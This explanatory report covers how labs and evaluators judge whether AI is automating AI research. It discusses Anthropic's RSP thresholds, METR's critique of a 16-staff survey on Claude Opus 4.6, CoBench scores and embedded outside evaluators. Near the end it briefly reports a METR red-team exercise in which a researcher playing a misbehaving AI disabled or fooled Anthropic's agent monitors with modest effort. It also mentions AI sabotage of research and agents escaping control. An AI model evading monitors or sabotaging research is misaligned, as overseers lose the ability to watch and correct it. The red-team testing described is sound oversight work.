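| Anthropic: progress is twice as fast | The trend in model capabilities, with records of staff and chips | Working out how much of the change is due to AI |
| OpenAI: a skilled engineer for every researcher | The gain from AI compared with work in 2024 | Hardly anyone at a lab still works as they did in 2024 |

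According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its plans for the automation threshold include logging all critical AI development work and having at least one outside party review its risk reports. Anthropic (2026) says it can still pause whenever it considers this appropriate.

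### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, an older version of the policy set the lower threshold for AI research at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this threshold now required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

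The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software. Five of the 16 participants initially chose an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

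Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used the survey to support the broader claim that Opus 4.6 had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the reasoning is sound, since a model that can't replace a beginner can't replace a whole research staff. But the argument also needed convincing evidence from the survey that the model couldn't replace a beginner, and it had to rule out that the model could dangerously accelerate research without replacing anyone.

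### METR's objections

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey did not justify such a confident conclusion. One reason was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 0.1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 40%. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

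The wording may also have encouraged low answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and staff were told at the start that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor problem, but it could easily have been avoided.

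Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, though some of the other 11 might also have misread the question. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard to change their minds. Even without such pressure, rechecking only the higher-risk answers could lower their number but not raise it.

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant problem because Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one had not answered. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

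The sample was also small. Five out of 16 is 31%, but even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, the share of all its researchers who would have answered this way could plausibly be from 11% to 59%. A larger survey would narrow that range but wouldn't make the answers more accurate. METR doubted that staff could judge how much a model might achieve with better tools, especially if they had hardly used the model.

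METR's most important objection is that AI could make progress much faster without replacing the research staff. It could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This objection would apply even to a perfect survey. METR therefore marked itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

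METR asked for an argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for fields such as weapons development without explaining why. METR thought this was probably right but had not investigated it in depth.

### Why METR still agreed with Anthropic

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly on the basis of other evidence:

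| Evidence | What it contributed |
|---|---|
| Survey of 16 staff | Little information about the level of risk |
| Private material from Anthropic on internal use, capability scores and the model's mistakes | Meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough by itself |
| METR's own tests | Evidence that the model could not do the research needed in key fields |
| Months of public use | No credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research |

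The public record is good evidence against full automation, because many people were using Opus 4.6 and some of them would probably have noticed if it could replace a team of scientists. The record is weaker evidence against acceleration inside AI companies, which don't publish most of what their staff do with models.

That record also didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR began its review on March 6 and published it on May 8, about three months after the release. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic seems to have been right about Opus 4.6, but it could have wrongly reached the same conclusion about a more capable model from the same evidence.

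Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. It had also let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to let the company redact a review but not veto it. If the company kept its veto, readers could not be sure whether a published review was typical or just one the company was willing to release.

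### The August 2026 Risk Report

In its next Risk Report, Anthropic found that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic therefore concluded that it had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE reports that it was less confident of this than before.

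The evidence was broader than in February. A blog commentary, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), describes a new internal test called CoBench. CoBench measures how often a model finds the root cause of problems that Anthropic has already solved, excluding those Claude Mythos Preview diagnoses reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

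| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| "Model 2" (internal only) | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's estimate for a full replacement | 85% |

These scores are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had described Mythos 5 as the most capable model it had trained. This is more surprising because CoBench left out problems that Mythos Preview handles reliably, which should have lowered Mythos Preview's score relative to other models'. CoBench may measure something narrower than general capability, or the difference may be noise. The 85% mark also reflects a judgment about how well success at diagnosing old problems predicts success in a whole job.

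Staff opinion had moved closer to the old threshold. Thezvi reports that a substantial number of engineers now thought Claude might be able to fully replace junior employees within several months. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human engineers at AI research. Both judgments could be true, because replacing a junior employee is a much lower standard than matching the engineering staff as a whole.

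Anthropic also compared its models' scores on its capability index with the trend it had projected from earlier progress. The Opus models were on trend, while the Mythos models were several months ahead. Anthropic did not think AI assistance had caused that jump, which matters because under its policy a doubling counts only if automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of it.

The doubling threshold is meant as an early warning. Anthropic's most serious concern is that automation could accelerate itself and produce the equivalent of a 1,000-fold to 10-billion-fold increase in compute within a year. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's earlier example, that increase equals 3 to 10.5 years of progress in one year. The threshold, two years of progress in one, leaves little margin below the bottom of that range.

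Anthropic also checked whether AI was speeding up work in other fields, as METR had suggested. Its estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from only one interview. In biotechnology, physical steps still limited the pace, so AI had not yet changed development times much.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, although it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Outsiders therefore can't learn about it from months of public use. Evidence from such use was an important part of METR's case for agreeing about Opus 4.6.

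### Close to the threshold

METR's October assessment put Anthropic very close to this threshold. Its main estimate of 1.9x falls just short of a doubling, but much of the interval around it lies above 2x.

When METR included other companies' models, its estimate was well below the threshold. But Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company expects as well as one it has observed, so a current figure slightly below two may not rule out meeting the threshold. If METR is right that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a doubling would probably meet the policy's requirement about cause. It might also do so under Tadepalli's estimate of less than half, because the policy doesn't give a percentage for "substantially".

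A vaguely worded threshold gives a company room to decide whether a model has crossed it. Thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or another lab would change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. But Anthropic had a legitimate reason to revise its wording in April 2026, when readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' productivity. A clearer definition is useful, but it would be more convincing if the company settled it well before a model came close to the threshold.

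Outside review could make such decisions more credible. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, has been able to request reviews of the company's risk reports. It had not requested one by the August report, though METR reviewed the research section anyway. Anthropic's policy calls for outside review once its models reach the automation threshold, but the company decides when they have reached it.

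### Measures that could settle more of the question

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of automation and its effects. Some are familiar, such as benchmarks, trials and staff surveys. Others track safety, for example by counting attempts by AI to sabotage research or listing what agents may do without approval. Four would help most with the causes of faster progress:

| Measure | What it would help show | Who could collect it |
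|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Whether AI saves time or moves it into prompting and checking | Companies, perhaps with tracking software from outside groups |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether faster progress comes from hiring | Companies; outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn |
| How computing power is divided between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Whether extra chips for research explain faster progress | Companies; outsiders can make rough estimates from spending |
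| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines | Companies, from their existing accounts |

Records of how researchers spend their time would replace several guesses. METR's transcript method counts half an hour of silent reading as no time, and Kwa had to assume that coding used to take half of a researcher's day. Software could record both reading and coding time if staff accept the loss of privacy, but it would miss the time they spend thinking away from the computer, and it can't show whether the work was any good.

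Headcount is useful mainly for ruling out hiring as the cause of faster progress. If the pace of progress doubles while headcount stays the same, hiring can't be the reason. But a stable headcount doesn't show that little automation has taken place. Automation might reduce the number of researchers a lab needs, or it might lead the lab to hire more because each can achieve more with AI.

The share of a lab's spending that goes to computing is easy to calculate, but it can rise even if agents aren't doing any more of the research. Suppose a lab spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on staff and everything else, so computing makes up 75%. If it doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 86%. A breakdown of how the lab uses its chips would show whether the extra computing went to training or to agents doing research.

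Companies would have to supply most of these data, and the breakdown of computing power is among the most commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect this breakdown and spending shares confidentially, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies but could hide one lab that was far ahead of the others.

Most of the measures record automation after it has happened, so even accurate data could arrive too late. If AI did everything except choose the direction of research, automating that last task might hardly change the share of work AI does but could greatly speed up progress. Companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues recommend that independent groups check the companies' figures.

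### Evaluators inside the labs

Two companies agreed in autumn 2026 to give outside evaluators much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can no longer veto their reports, as it could in the spring, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

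OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal because the share of research led by AI can rise as quickly as it has at Anthropic.

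One METR researcher had already spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents, according to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026). Playing a misbehaving AI, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the software had monitored them too. The researcher needed access to the working system to learn this and could not have learned it from a finished report.

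The same kind of access could improve the evidence on research speed. An evaluator who can see the original records could check whether a company counted a missing survey answer as a no. They could also compare the pace of progress with changes in staff and chips, or ask engineers whether an agent really led a project. How much of this they can do depends on what each agreement allows.

Redactions still limit what the public learns. Anthropic's redactions to the October assessment removed important evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents at four companies might escape human control, states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can use such a statement to judge how much of the reasoning they can check, but they still have to trust METR's account of what is missing.

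Evaluators also can't inspect evidence that nobody has collected. They could suggest that a lab run a randomised trial when it gives its staff a new model, but the lab would have to agree.
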